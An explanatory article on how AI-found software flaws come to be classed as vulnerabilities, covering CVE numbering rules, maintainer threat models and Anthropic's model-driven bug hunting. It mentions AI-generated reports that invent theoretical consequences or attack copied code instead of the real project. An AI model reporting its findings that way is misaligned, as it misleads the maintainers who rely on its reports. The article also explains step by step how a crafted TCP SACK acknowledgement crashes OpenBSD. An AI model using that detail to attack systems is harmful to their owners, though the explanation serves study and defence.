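# Who decides whether an AI-found flaw counts as a security vulnerability

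## Bugs, vulnerabilities and the people who tell them apart

When an AI model reports that a program crashes on a malformed file, five parties may classify the crash differently. The company running the model logs it as a possible vulnerability. An outside security firm reproduces the crash and rates it as less serious than the model did. The program's maintainers fix it as an ordinary bug, without an announcement. An organisation that issues public identifiers for vulnerabilities assigns it one anyway, and a business that uses the program reads the entry and decides the fix can wait. All five can understand the code correctly and still disagree about who might supply the file or what the developers promised the program would withstand.

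Security people argued about which bugs count as vulnerabilities long before language models existed. These arguments matter more now because models produce thousands of reports, and any total of "vulnerabilities found" depends on who decided what counted.

### One crash in a file parser

Suppose a small program reads a photo catalogue file and prints the titles of the pictures. The file's header gives the number of pictures, and the program uses that number without comparing it to the length of the file. If the header gives 1,000 but the file holds three, the program reads past the end of its data and the operating system kills it.

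The developers did not intend that, so it is a *bug*. The type of mistake that caused it, reading beyond the end of a buffer, is a *weakness*. MITRE, the US non-profit that keeps the standard list of such mistakes, defines a weakness in its *CWE Glossary* as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities "under certain circumstances". A *vulnerability* is, roughly, a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm. An *exploit* is whatever does the harm in practice, here perhaps just the malformed file. *Severity* is a rating of how bad the harm would be.

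Suppose a photographer runs the program at home on her own catalogue. A damaged file crashes it, and she restores a backup. No attacker is involved, so a maintainer could fairly call this "just a bug", meaning a real defect with no security impact worth an advisory. If the same program runs behind a public website that accepts catalogues from anyone, a stranger with a tiny file can repeatedly take the service down for every other user. Most people would call this a vulnerability, even though the code is the same.

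Small details of the set-up can reverse the answer again. If the website starts a fresh copy of the program for each upload, the crash affects only the person who sent the bad file. If the photographer opens catalogues that strangers email to her, a crash wastes a few seconds of her time, but a flaw that let the sender run code would give them control of her computer.

CERT/CC, a long-standing US centre for coordinating vulnerability reports, distinguishes a *product* (the software as released) from an *instance* (one particular deployment of it), much as one might distinguish a make and model of car from an individual car. Public vulnerability records mostly describe products, even though the harm happens to instances, so somebody has to decide which uses count for the product as a whole.

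In 2026, a flaw similar to the one in the invented parser turned up in readelf, a tool in the widely used GNU Binutils set that displays the contents of compiled program files. A crafted file could crash it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) condenses judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10, and SUSE, a company that distributes Linux, lists the scores for this flaw side by side. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) both gave it 7.5, which counts as high, while SUSE gave it 3.3, which counts as low. As with the website and the photographer, the scores describe different situations. CISA and the NVD scored an attack that arrives over a network, needs no action by a user and causes a serious loss of service. SUSE scored an attack on a local machine, where a user has to open the file and the loss is minor. The flaw's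 record also carries a note that third parties dispute it because the crash occurred only in pre-release code.

### The two halves of the official definition

The main public catalogue of vulnerabilities is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each record has a unique identifier, the CVE ID, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) contain the definition of a vulnerability that matters most in practice. The first part covers weaknesses that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", meaning that secrets leak, data changes or a service stops. The second part covers any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy".

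Only a semicolon joins the two conditions, so it is unclear whether a flaw has to meet both. The surrounding rules suggest that either is enough. Under those rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count, and the examples of impact include greater access for an attacker, reduced availability, "or another violation of security policy".

A security policy in this sense is the set of behaviours that are valid for a product in the setting where it runs. MITRE note that it is "generally implicit", reflected in the code or in the programmer's assumptions, though a project can write it down. Once a project does so, its promises become part of the test for whether a flaw is a vulnerability. The written version is usually called a *threat model*, and it states which attackers the project defends against, what those attackers may control, and what the project does not promise to protect.

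Other bodies define vulnerabilities differently. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* uses only the policy half of the definition, while NVD's *Vulnerabilities* page still quotes an older CVE wording that has only the harm half. NIST, the US standards agency, collects many definitions in its glossary, and one is broad enough to cover any software mistake that causes unintended behaviour, which would erase the distinction between bugs and vulnerabilities. An early CVE Program statement tried to accommodate the disagreement by separating "universal" vulnerabilities, which are problems under every reasonable security policy, from "exposures", which violate only some policies and gave CVE its E.

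GNU Binutils has a written policy that excludes many crashes from counting as vulnerabilities. The policy, *Binutils Security Process*, assumes that the tools are given trusted input and says that anyone with untrusted files should run the tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. A crash on a crafted file is a security bug only if it breaches a trust boundary, for example by letting the attacker run code as another user. Crashes in readelf and the other inspection tools do not qualify.

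In April 2026 Red Hat, another Linux company, published a CVE record that conflicted with this policy. CVE-2026-6846 describes a crafted file that overflows memory in the binutils linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into a finished program. NVD's copy of the description lists "arbitrary code execution" as a possible result, meaning that an attacker could run their own commands. The same day, Nick Clifton, a binutils maintainer who also works at Red Hat, replied in Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-6846 binutils* (2026) that the flaw is not a security issue under the project's policy. He accepted that the linker could crash, but wrote that the bug could not make it produce a compromised program or be used to compromise the system.

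More testing could settle the factual part of that disagreement, which is about what the overflow can do, but not whether feeding a linker a hostile file is an attack at all. Two weeks later Clifton (2026), in *RFC*, proposed stating the trusted-input assumption explicitly in the policy, because almost all recent CVEs for binutils had come from fuzzed (randomly corrupted) input crashing one of the tools. Two other developers endorsed the change the same day.

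A project could avoid acknowledging vulnerabilities by defining them as ordinary bugs. This concern is partly justified, since people do inspect suspicious files with tools like readelf, whatever the documentation recommends. But the binutils position has a justification beyond convenience. SUSE point out that people normally go on to run the code that binutils processes, so an attacker who can supply the file could put malicious code in it instead of exploiting a crash. Because the CVE definition includes the word "implicit", users could still argue that they were entitled to expect something the project never wrote down.

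### How a model produces a finding

Here, a *finding* is a suspected flaw that an AI system has flagged but no one has yet ruled on. Little is needed to qualify. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), which accompanies the AI company's public tally, counts "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" from its Claude models as a candidate.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used one of those models to look for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. They had the model rate each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold interesting bugs, then started separate copies of the model on different files, the most promising first. They essentially asked each copy to find a security vulnerability. Each copy read the code,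 guessed at what might go wrong, and ran the program to check, adding debugging code where that helped. It then either stated that it had found nothing or wrote a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem. A final copy of the model judged whether each report was "real and interesting", to weed out trivial cases.

One large class of flaws can be checked mechanically. The tool AddressSanitizer adds checks to a program so that the program halts with a report when it accesses memory it should not. A model can describe a plausible flaw that doesn't exist, but it cannot make AddressSanitizer report a bad memory access that never happened. All 112 Firefox bugs that the Anthropic team sent Mozilla from an earlier model proved to be real, so none was a *false positive*, a finding that describes no real defect.

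The tool shows that the program misused memory on a given input. It does not show whether an attacker could ever supply that input, or what the attacker would gain. Some reproducible crashes do not even occur in the program under discussion. Maintainers and security engineers writing guidance for CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and many other open-source projects, complain of reports in which a model copied code out of a project and attacked the copy. They ask for a proof of concept (code that exploits the real application through its real interfaces) and for evidence that the problem is "a vulnerability, and not just a bug".

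A flaw can also be a vulnerability without causing a crash. A missing permission check may let a stranger read private files, but AddressSanitizer won't report it because nothing crashes. To recognize the flaw, someone has to know who was supposed to have access.

A bug can also become a vulnerability years after someone wrote it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of FFmpeg, a library that many services use to decode video. Its decoder for the H.264 format keeps a table of which "slice" of the picture each block belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 to mean "none yet". Real video has a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536. One slice's number then matches the "none yet" marker, and the decoder writes outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003, but by the researchers' account it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised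 the code around it. A reviewer who called it harmless in 2005 would have been right at the time. The researchers don't consider even the later version critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes and would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

### What each party can decide

The AI developer or independent researcher who finds a flaw first chooses whether to report it, how serious to call it and when to make it public. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for reports from January 2027 onwards, the company aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or sooner if a patch comes out. It can do so even if the maintainer hasn't replied. But a finder cannot make a project accept its assessment, and under its policy Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree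 on severity.

Some findings then go to an outside triage firm; Anthropic uses six. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the reviewers reproduce the issue, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write the report for the maintainer. They judge whether the flaw is real. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts a finding as a true positive even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it falls outside the project's threat model. So a firm can confirm a finding and the maintainer can call it just a bug without contradicting the firm. Other reports go to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

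The maintainer knows the code best and usually controls the threat model. In CNCF's example, software that already requires root access, meaning full control of the machine, does not have a vulnerability just because it takes privileged actions. Maintainers decide whether to change the code and whether to publish an advisory. An advisory on GitHub gets its own identifier, a GHSA (GitHub Security Advisory), and one flaw may carry both a GHSA and a CVE ID. Maintainers can also fix a flaw and publish nothing, but they cannot always keep it out of the CVE catalogue, as has happened more than once with binutils. One binutils crash reached Red Hat's tracker with a CVE ID already attached, and the developer who closed the ticket could only object, in Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2025-69651 binutils* (2026), that "this is not a security issue".

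CVE IDs are assigned by CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised to do so within a defined scope. The CNA is often the software's supplier, in which case the maintainers and the CNA are the same people. It can also be a national response team, a research group or a company that runs bug bounties. The CNA decides whether a flaw meets the definition of a vulnerability and how many identifiers it needs, and it writes the record, but it cannot make anyone fix the code. Organisations called Roots oversee the CNAs, and a CNA of last resort assigns identifiers where no other CNA will or can, under rules covered in a later section.

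The NVD republishes every CVE record and has traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected products. It cannot reject a record, because that decision belongs to the CVE Program (NVD, 2022). After a surge in submissions, NIST, which runs the database, announced that from 15 April it would prioritise records meeting certain criteria and would no longer routinely add its own score where a CNA had supplied one (NIST, 2026). For many flaws, the NVD will therefore show only the CNA's score.

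Finally, customers decide what to patch and in what order. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, NVD scores only a flaw's innate characteristics and provides a calculator with which users can adjust the score to their own circumstances. The same page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Customers cannot change the public label, though they can ask for corrections. They know whether their copy of the parser runs on a photographer's laptop or behind a public website, which nobody earlier in the chain can know for certain.

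## How maintainers test a bug for security impact

When a project receives a report of a reproducible crash, nobody disputes that the program misbehaves. The maintainer has to work out whether one person could use the misbehaviour to harm another. No standard procedure exists for this, but the policies that projects have written down rely on much the same questions. It saves effort to take them in roughly this order, because a firm "no" to any of the first three usually settles the matter:

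1. Can an attacker supply the input?
2. Does that input reach the faulty code in normal use?
3. Does the attacker gain anything they did not already have?
4. Does the documentation describe the behaviour?
5. Does the project promise to defend the boundary that the attacker crosses?
6. If the only result is a crash, is that enough?

In May 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core program that controls a machine's hardware and isolates its users from one another, published detailed guidance on which bugs count as security vulnerabilities. Tarreau (2026) proposed the text in *Documentation* because automated tools were driving up the number of security reports, though most of the bugs were ordinary. In the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*, Jonathan Corbet, who forwarded the document for inclusion, wrote that the developers wanted it out quickly "on the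 theory that some of the bug reporters might actually read" it.

The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVE IDs for software written in Erlang and related programming languages, has a shorter test. A bug gets an ID only if it is in released software, an attacker can trigger it, it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it violates the intended security model. So the foundation requires both parts of the CVE Program's definition, harm and a policy violation.

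### Can an attacker supply the input?

A bug is more likely to count as a vulnerability if it can be triggered by data that arrives over a network, in an upload or from another user's account. It is less likely to count if the trigger is a configuration file that only the machine's owner can edit, since the owner already has easier ways to damage the machine.

Judging a bug's security impact is harder when one person prepares the data and another feeds it to the program. Linux developers treat a crash caused by a maliciously crafted disk image as an ordinary bug. Mounting a disk, which means attaching it so that its files become readable, takes special privileges, and *The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that "the administrator is responsible for the media they mount". That is reasonable for somebody running a server with their own disks. It is less convincing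 for a laptop that automatically mounts any USB stick plugged into it, because the owner never decides to trust the data and the person who prepared it doesn't need the privilege to mount it.

### Does the input reach the code in normal use?

A researcher or a model can write a small test program that calls an internal function directly and crashes it with arguments that no real caller would pass. The Erlang foundation does not count such crashes as vulnerabilities. In Elixir, for example, a developer can mark a module as internal, and a flaw that an attacker can exploit only by calling that module directly is not a vulnerability. An internal function is still exposed, however, if a public function passes it untrusted data unchecked.

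The kernel's longer list of abnormal conditions includes unmaintained versions, unfinished drivers, debugging features, and simulated machines with tens of millions of threads. It also includes attacks that need billions of attempts, which ordinary monitoring would catch long before they succeeded.

Maintainers should test the software set up as people really run it, but they tend to go wrong by assuming that the input will be normal too. An attacker can send the software any data. If no real file looks like the one that triggers a bug, that explains why the bug went unnoticed, but an attacker can still make such a file.

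Another risky shortcut is to judge a bug's impact by how recently the code has changed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* advises reporters that if nobody has touched a file for over a year and one person maintains it, it probably has almost no exposed users. This is a fair guess for a driver for obsolete hardware, but people also leave code alone because it works, so an unchanged file may still have many users.

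### Does the attacker gain anything new?

Someone who already has full control of a machine gains nothing from a bug that lets them crash it. The kernel developers therefore don't count anything done by root as a vulnerability, or anything done by a user who already has the permission the action requires. They also separate vulnerabilities from "weaknesses", which they define (slightly differently from MITRE) as bugs that let an attacker break one protection only after breaking another.

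Leaked memory addresses illustrate that distinction. The kernel can load at a random position in memory so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know which addresses to target. A bug that reveals a kernel address undoes this defence but doesn't by itself give anyone access to the system. Under the threat model, such leaks "are not vulnerabilities, though they must be reported and fixed".

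However, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic says the Mythos model can combine three, four or five flaws that individually achieve little (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Some of the attacks on Linux that Carlini and colleagues describe relied on getting around this randomisation. Most leaks will never become part of an attack, so this is not a good reason to call every leak a vulnerability. But the instruction to fix them anyway is more important now than when building such a chain took an expert weeks.

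According to the Linux kernel documentation, many AI-generated reports "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences". The kernel's developers instead ask reporters for a checkable claim about what the bug makes possible, such as that it lets any user take control of the network settings. They also ask reporters to have their AI tool read the kernel's threat model before it assesses the impact.

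### What has the project documented, and what has it promised?

The curl project does not count documented behaviour as a vulnerability. For example, if a program's manual says that a feature runs any commands in a file, a report that it does so describes the intended design. The Erlang foundation likewise doubts that a flaw qualifies if users can encounter it only by ignoring warnings.

Documentation can also make a bug count as a security flaw. In April 2025 the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, fixed a setting in their remote-login server that was supposed to turn off two kinds of forwarding (passing other connections through a login session). The setting had failed to do so "as documented", and OpenBSD listed the repair as a security fix. Without the documentation, it would have been hard to say what had gone wrong.

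Maintainers can rely too heavily on documentation. Few users will read a warning on page 200, and a warning added after a report arrives only shows what the maintainers wish they had promised. Even a plain description of a feature doesn't prove that anyone considered how an attacker could use it.

A project may list its security guarantees. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an ordinary user can by default keep files, memory and running programs private from other ordinary users. A user without special permissions cannot change the kernel's settings or bring the system down. A bug that breaks one of these guarantees is a security breach. The kernel's extra defences against processor flaws are "best-effort measures", so an attack that gets past one of them does not break a guarantee.

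Writing the promises down still leaves room for argument. The kernel's threat model opens with a promise that local users get a "fair share" of the machine's resources. In June 2026 a developer, Askar Safin, objected that this wording would make an unfair scheduler (the part of the kernel that divides up processor time) a security bug. Greg KH (2026), in *Documentation*, replied, "Within reason of course, please use your best judgement." In his earlier exchange with Tarreau, Greg KH had expected the list of exclusions to get long, "which is a good thing". A longer list will leave fewer cases to judgement, but the people whose code is under review are also writing the list.

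### Does a crash alone count?

A crash can count as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's definition because it harms availability. Whether it does depends on who loses the service. The Erlang foundation regards a function that crashes on invalid input as having a bug rather than a vulnerability, "unless that crash can be triggered across a trust boundary". On the photo-catalogue website, that depended on whether all the visitors shared one running copy of the program, because one visitor could then crash it for the others.

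A bug that seems only to crash a program is sometimes more serious. If the program crashes because it wrote to the wrong place in memory, a more carefully built input may make it write something the attacker can use. Other crashes can't be exploited any further. The maintainer needs to know which kind a crash is before considering whether a crash alone counts as a vulnerability.

### One bug under different policies

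The photo-catalogue program from the previous section crashes on a malformed file, and projects would classify that crash differently. GNU Binutils assumes trusted input, so it would treat the crash as an ordinary bug. If the same flaw were in an Erlang library that websites commonly used to read uploads, and one bad file stopped the service for everyone, it would probably qualify for a CVE ID under the foundation's conditions. In the Linux kernel code that reads disks, a crash caused by a bad disk image would also be an ordinary bug. But if a user with no special permissions could crash the machine through that code without using a bad disk image, it would count as a vulnerability, because the kernel's developers promise to prevent that.

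Linux also sets a stricter threshold for its private security mailing list, which is for urgent bugs that an attacker can easily exploit on a correctly configured production system and that pose "an imminent threat to many users". A bug can violate the threat model without meeting that threshold. Anyone who finds a bug with AI help must treat it as public knowledge, because in the security team's experience several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. The finder keeps the code that triggers the bug private and sends it only if maintainers ask. AI-found Linux bugs therefore go to public lists because of how they were found, and a bug reported there may well be a vulnerability. The security team leaves assigning CVE IDs to a separate group.

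### The 27-year-old crash in OpenBSD

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with three examples of what the model had found. The first was a vulnerability in OpenBSD that let an attacker "remotely crash any machine running the operating system just by connecting to it". OpenBSD had already released a patch for it under the heading "RELIABILITY FIX".

The flaw concerns TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data in order. The sender numbers the bytes, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. An option called selective acknowledgement (SACK) lets the receiver report that later bytes have arrived when earlier ones are missing, so the sender only has to resend the missing bytes. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps, called holes. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list has one hole, 11 to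 14.

When an acknowledgement comes in, the kernel goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any hole that the acknowledgement covers. It may then add a hole to the end of the list. Carlini and colleagues explain that the code checked whether the end of the acknowledged range was plausible but didn't check the start. This was usually harmless, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10.

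The crash happens if a single acknowledgement deletes the only hole in the list and also makes the kernel add a new one. The kernel tries to attach the new hole to the last one on the list, but the list is empty, so it writes to an invalid address. For both things to happen, the start of the acknowledged range has to be no higher than the start of the hole and also higher than every byte acknowledged so far, which is impossible with ordinary numbers.

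TCP's byte numbers are 32 bits long and wrap round to zero, so OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works if the numbers are within 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) of each other, as real ones always are. But an attacker can choose a starting number about 2³¹ away from the real data. The sign is then wrong in both comparisons, and the kernel accepts an impossible condition as true.

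OpenBSD (2026) fixed this with two small checks. One ignores an acknowledgement that starts too early, and the other makes sure that a last hole exists before the kernel attaches anything to it. In an old comment just below the second check, a programmer wrote that the last hole is "not NULL", meaning that it exists.

On most of the six questions, the OpenBSD bug looks like a vulnerability. Anyone who can exchange TCP traffic with the machine can supply the input, and the code runs in an ordinary set-up. An attacker can repeatedly crash someone else's computer, but cannot get data or run code. Nobody intended or documented the behaviour. Whether the bug counts as a vulnerability depends on whether OpenBSD promises to withstand remote crashes, and whether a crash alone is enough.

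In *OpenBSD 7.9*, a report for the German technology site heise, Plura asks whether the bug was as dramatic as Anthropic presented it. Plura notes that an attack of this kind has probably never happened, and that random testing would have found the bug only by hitting an offset of 2,147,483,648. These points help explain how the flaw survived for 27 years, but they don't make it less dangerous when an attacker knows how it works.

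Anthropic's wording was a little loose too, since connecting alone doesn't crash a machine. The attacker has to send a specially made acknowledgement. In their technical account, Carlini and colleagues limit the claim to any OpenBSD machine "that responds over TCP". They call the flaw the most critical they found in OpenBSD in a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini calls it "a bug" in a video about the project that Willison quotes.

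OpenBSD's entry describes the bug in one sentence: "TCP packets with invalid SACK options could crash the kernel." The developers gave no reason for the label there, in the patch, or in the announcement, *OpenBSD Errata* (bluhm, 2026). The announcement is dated 21 March and the entry for OpenBSD 7.8 is dated 25 March. Both dates are about two weeks before Anthropic's publicity, so the label was not a response to it.

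This is also consistent with OpenBSD's past practice. In 2019, OpenBSD listed the patches for two other bugs as reliability fixes. Both bugs let an incoming packet crash the kernel, but one required a particular kind of program to be running, and the default firewall settings blocked the other. In April 2026, OpenBSD gave the same label to the fix for a flaw that let a malicious server crash a program that fetches internet routing data.

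At most, the entries show that OpenBSD's developers often, but not always, file a pure crash under reliability. One exception came in October 2024, when the project issued a "SECURITY FIX" for maliciously constructed domain-name data that could slow down or stop a service, without mentioning any worse effect.

### The label and the CVE ID are separate facts

It would be natural to assume that security fixes get CVE IDs and reliability fixes don't. Four OpenBSD entries from March and April 2026 cover every combination:

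| Fix | Problem | OpenBSD's label | CVE IDs in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP SACK | Packets crash the kernel | Reliability | None |
| libexpat | Denial of service | Reliability | Three |
| iked | Memory-reading error and a crash | Security | None |
| X server | Several vulnerabilities | Security | Five |

OpenBSD announced the libexpat and SACK patches together. Libexpat is a widely used library for reading XML files, written by a separate project. The libexpat entry describes the flaws as a "denial of service due to NULL dereference and infinite loop". The SACK bug has a similar effect but takes down the whole machine. The library's flaws had CVE IDs that anyone shipping it could cite. The fix to iked, OpenBSD's own program for setting up encrypted connections, is labeled as a security fix, but its entry has no CVE ID.

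The SACK flaw seems never to have received a CVE ID. Neither the entry nor the patch has one, and WatchStack's index of OpenBSD CVE records, *openbsd*, lists no records between March 2025 and April 2026, though the index may be incomplete.

Both neighbouring records describe arguably milder flaws. Tenable's *CVE-2025-30334* (2025) describes how traffic sent through wg, OpenBSD's version of the WireGuard system for encrypted tunnels between machines, could crash the kernel. Its score of 6.5 out of 10 assumes an attacker who already has some privileges, whereas the SACK attacker needs none. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-41285* (2026) describes an endless loop in two background programs. It scores 4.3, and an attacker has to be on the same local network to cause it.

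OpenBSD's SACK code has CVE records from earlier years. Tenable's *CVE-2005-0960* (2005) covers flaws that let a remote attacker crash the system or use up its memory. In 2019 Check Point found that an attacker could make the list of holes extremely long, so that each new acknowledgement took more work to process. Check Point Research's *TCP SACK security issue in OpenBSD* warned that this might eventually lead to a denial of service, and the developers capped the list at 128 holes. OpenBSD (2019) said only that an attacker "could possibly slow down the system temporarily". The flaw has a CVE ID and a score of 7.5. Intruder's *CVE-2019-8460* gives a Check Point address as the source of the record, so the ID came from the finder and doesn't reflect OpenBSD's view of the bug.

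Developers of closely related software have treated remote denial of service as a security matter. On 26 March 2026, within days of the SACK patch, FreeBSD's developers published a security advisory and a CVE record for a remote attack on their own TCP code, which GCVE (2026) lists. CIRCL's *CVE-1999-0001 (GCVE-0-1999-0001)* (2000) describes the lowest-numbered CVE, a remote crash or hang in network code descended from BSD, the common ancestor of FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Its references include an OpenBSD errata page.

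OpenBSD boasts of "only two remote holes in the default install" in some 30 years, a phrase Plura repeats. Counting those older records and the 2026 crash, more than two flaws have let a remote attacker disrupt OpenBSD. "Hole" therefore evidently means something worse than denial of service, rather than any remotely exploitable vulnerability in the CVE Program's sense.

By that definition, Anthropic was entitled to call the SACK flaw a vulnerability. An attacker can exploit it to harm the availability of somebody else's system. OpenBSD's heading doesn't contradict this, because the project never stated that the crash had no security impact.

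### How far to trust the maintainer's verdict

The best argument for leaving the decision to maintainers is that nobody else knows what the software is for. An outsider can read every line of the Linux code that handles disks and never learn that its developers expect an administrator to make sure the disk can be trusted. Most of the bugs sent to the kernel's security team are ordinary ones, which the Linux kernel documentation attributes to reporters not knowing the threat model. Each ordinary bug on the security list takes time away from real vulnerabilities. When only a few people handle a bug in private, they are also less likely to notice that the fix breaks a legitimate use.

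However, people use software in ways its developers never planned, and attackers target it as users have installed it. The kernel's developers partly concede this by acknowledging in their threat model that Linux distributions, the organisations that package the kernel into complete systems, "have their own threat model" and default settings. A distribution that mounts USB sticks automatically has made a choice that the kernel's developers left to an administrator, so it can't rely on their judgement that a malicious disk image is harmless.

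Maintainers can also be wrong about what their own code does. The comment in OpenBSD's SACK code shows that a programmer had considered the missing hole and ruled it out. The programmer knew what the code was meant to do and still got this wrong, as a working demonstration showed.

How much weight a maintainer's judgment should carry depends on the question. It is close to final on what the project has promised, and strong evidence on which set-ups the project supports. A distribution or a large user may know more about how people actually deploy the software. A test that anyone can repeat outweighs all of their opinions on what an attacker can achieve with a given input. If a maintainer says only "not a security issue", readers can't tell which of these questions the judgment rests on. If the maintainer adds "because only an administrator can mount a disk", a user whose laptop automatically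 mounts every USB stick can see that the reason doesn't apply there.

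## How CVE rules settle or leave open a disagreement

A maintainer who calls a crash "just a bug" has decided what the project will do about it. Whether the crash also gets a CVE ID depends on the CVE Program's rules for CNAs. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026 and does not change earlier ID assignments or records.

The CVE rules use capitalised words to show how binding each rule is. MUST and MUST NOT mark requirements and prohibitions, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT mark recommendations, and MAY marks an option. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, while many of those on who has to act next are mandatory. This makes it easier to show that a CNA skipped a required step than that it reached a verdict the rules forbid.

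### What a CNA should count as a vulnerability

If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs SHOULD agree (rule 4.1.1). No matching rule applies when a supplier determines that its product has no vulnerability. Another CNA considering assigning an ID SHOULD try in good faith to notify the supplier, but it has no duty to accept the supplier's denial. For example, rule 4.1.1 did not oblige Red Hat to follow the binutils policy when Red Hat published its record for the linker.

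The rules don't include a reason for this imbalance. One plausible reason is that a supplier may benefit from denying a real flaw in its own product but seldom benefits from inventing one.

Rule 4.4.3 also favors assigning an ID. A CNA that still cannot make a clear decision after a reasonable effort SHOULD assign one, so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. In a close case, a CVE ID may therefore mean only that the CNA could not rule out a vulnerability. This matters for AI findings because a model can write a plausible report that takes an expert days to confirm or refute. The CNA still has to make a reasonable effort first, and it needs "reasonable evidence" before the normal conditions for assignment apply.

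The requirement of a security impact (4.1.2) is likewise only a recommendation. Four further rules deal with recurring arguments:

- Insecure default settings SHOULD count, particularly if they behave in surprising, poorly documented ways or let an attacker straight in. A CNA MAY make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known (4.1.3).
- Physical attacks SHOULD NOT count unless the product claims to resist them, as a device does if it erases its data after several failed logins (4.1.4).
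- Flooding a service with traffic SHOULD NOT count, although the lack of a common defence against flooding MAY (4.1.5).
- Getting round an inherently imperfect defence SHOULD NOT count, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw (4.1.6). This fits the Linux developers' view of leaked kernel addresses.

These rules don't settle whether the crash in the photo-catalogue program is a vulnerability, because a tiny malformed file causes it, rather than a flood or the program's defaults. The CNA still has to decide who loses the service and what users could expect of the program. Rule 4.4 lists the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy" among the matters a CNA judges for itself. If the judgement is significant or unusual, the CNA SHOULD consult others.

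### Who gets the first say

A CNA SHOULD assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or will become public, and the product falls within its scope. It SHOULD also disclose the flaw and assign an ID if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier or the CNA needs to act or assess the risk (4.2.2). Because these are recommendations, a CNA can accept that a vulnerability exists and still decline to give it an ID. Some CNAs assign IDs only above a certain level of risk, a policy that MITRE, which runs one of the CNAs of last resort, calls a "bug bar".

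The CVE rules require anyone who wants a CVE ID to go first to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is usually the supplier. Version 4.0 of the rules introduced this *right of first refusal* in 2024, and the CVE Program's podcast, We Speak CVE, presented it as a new fundamental concept in the episode *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*.

Only CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can assign CVE IDs. If a volunteer's project is not a CNA, MITRE prefers that the volunteer request the ID, but it accepts a request from the finder if the volunteer is unwilling or unreachable. To save effort, a CNA of last resort is allowed to skip notifying suppliers that are not CNAs, so the project's maintainer may first learn of a record after it is published. MITRE reports that disputes are more common after publication than before.

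The finder may also be the CNA. AISLE, a security firm that has reported hundreds of flaws in open-source projects, became a CNA for its own products in July 2026. According to ThreatCluster's *AISLE Expands CVE Numbering Authority Scope Under ENISA* (2026), on 26 August AISLE gained the power to assign IDs to flaws its research finds in other people's software, if no other CNA covers that software. For those projects, AISLE can find a flaw, decide that it is a vulnerability and publish the record, though the maintainers can object afterwards.

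### One crash by two routes

Suppose a model finds the crash in the photo-catalogue program, which its developers now distribute as a library for websites. A researcher confirms the crash and asks for a CVE ID. The developers run their own CNA, and they treat files as trusted in their threat model.

If nobody has published the flaw and the developers' CNA decides it is not a vulnerability, the researcher must use the dispute process (4.2.1.3). The researcher has to make the case in writing, first to the same CNA.

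If the flaw is already public, the steps are different (4.2.1.2):

1. The researcher contacts the developers' CNA.
2. The CNA refuses within 72 hours, or doesn't respond in that time, or has already documented that it won't assign.
3. A Root MUST determine whether a vulnerability exists.
4. If the Root finds that one does, it MUST direct a CNA of last resort, or another CNA with appropriate scope, to assign an ID. This has to happen within 72 hours of the Root learning of the refusal.

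Publication moves the burden from the researcher to the Root. This gives a researcher who expects a refusal a reason to publish first, which puts website owners at risk if the crash turns out to be worse than it looks. The developers can't easily object, since they consider the crash harmless. They will probably also fix it in public like any other bug, which can reveal it anyway.

The 72-hour limit in the last step applies only if the Root decides in the researcher's favour. Rule 4.2.1.2 sets no deadline for deciding that there is no vulnerability. The two routes can merge, because disagreements with a CNA's decision MUST follow the dispute policy (4.4.1), with no exception for public flaws. MITRE treats an instruction to assign a CVE ID despite a CNA's refusal as the result of a dispute about validity, and puts the request in the same queue as every other submission. The queue may be long,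 since MITRE attributes the difficulties that producers and users of vulnerability data face in 2026 largely to expanded AI capabilities.

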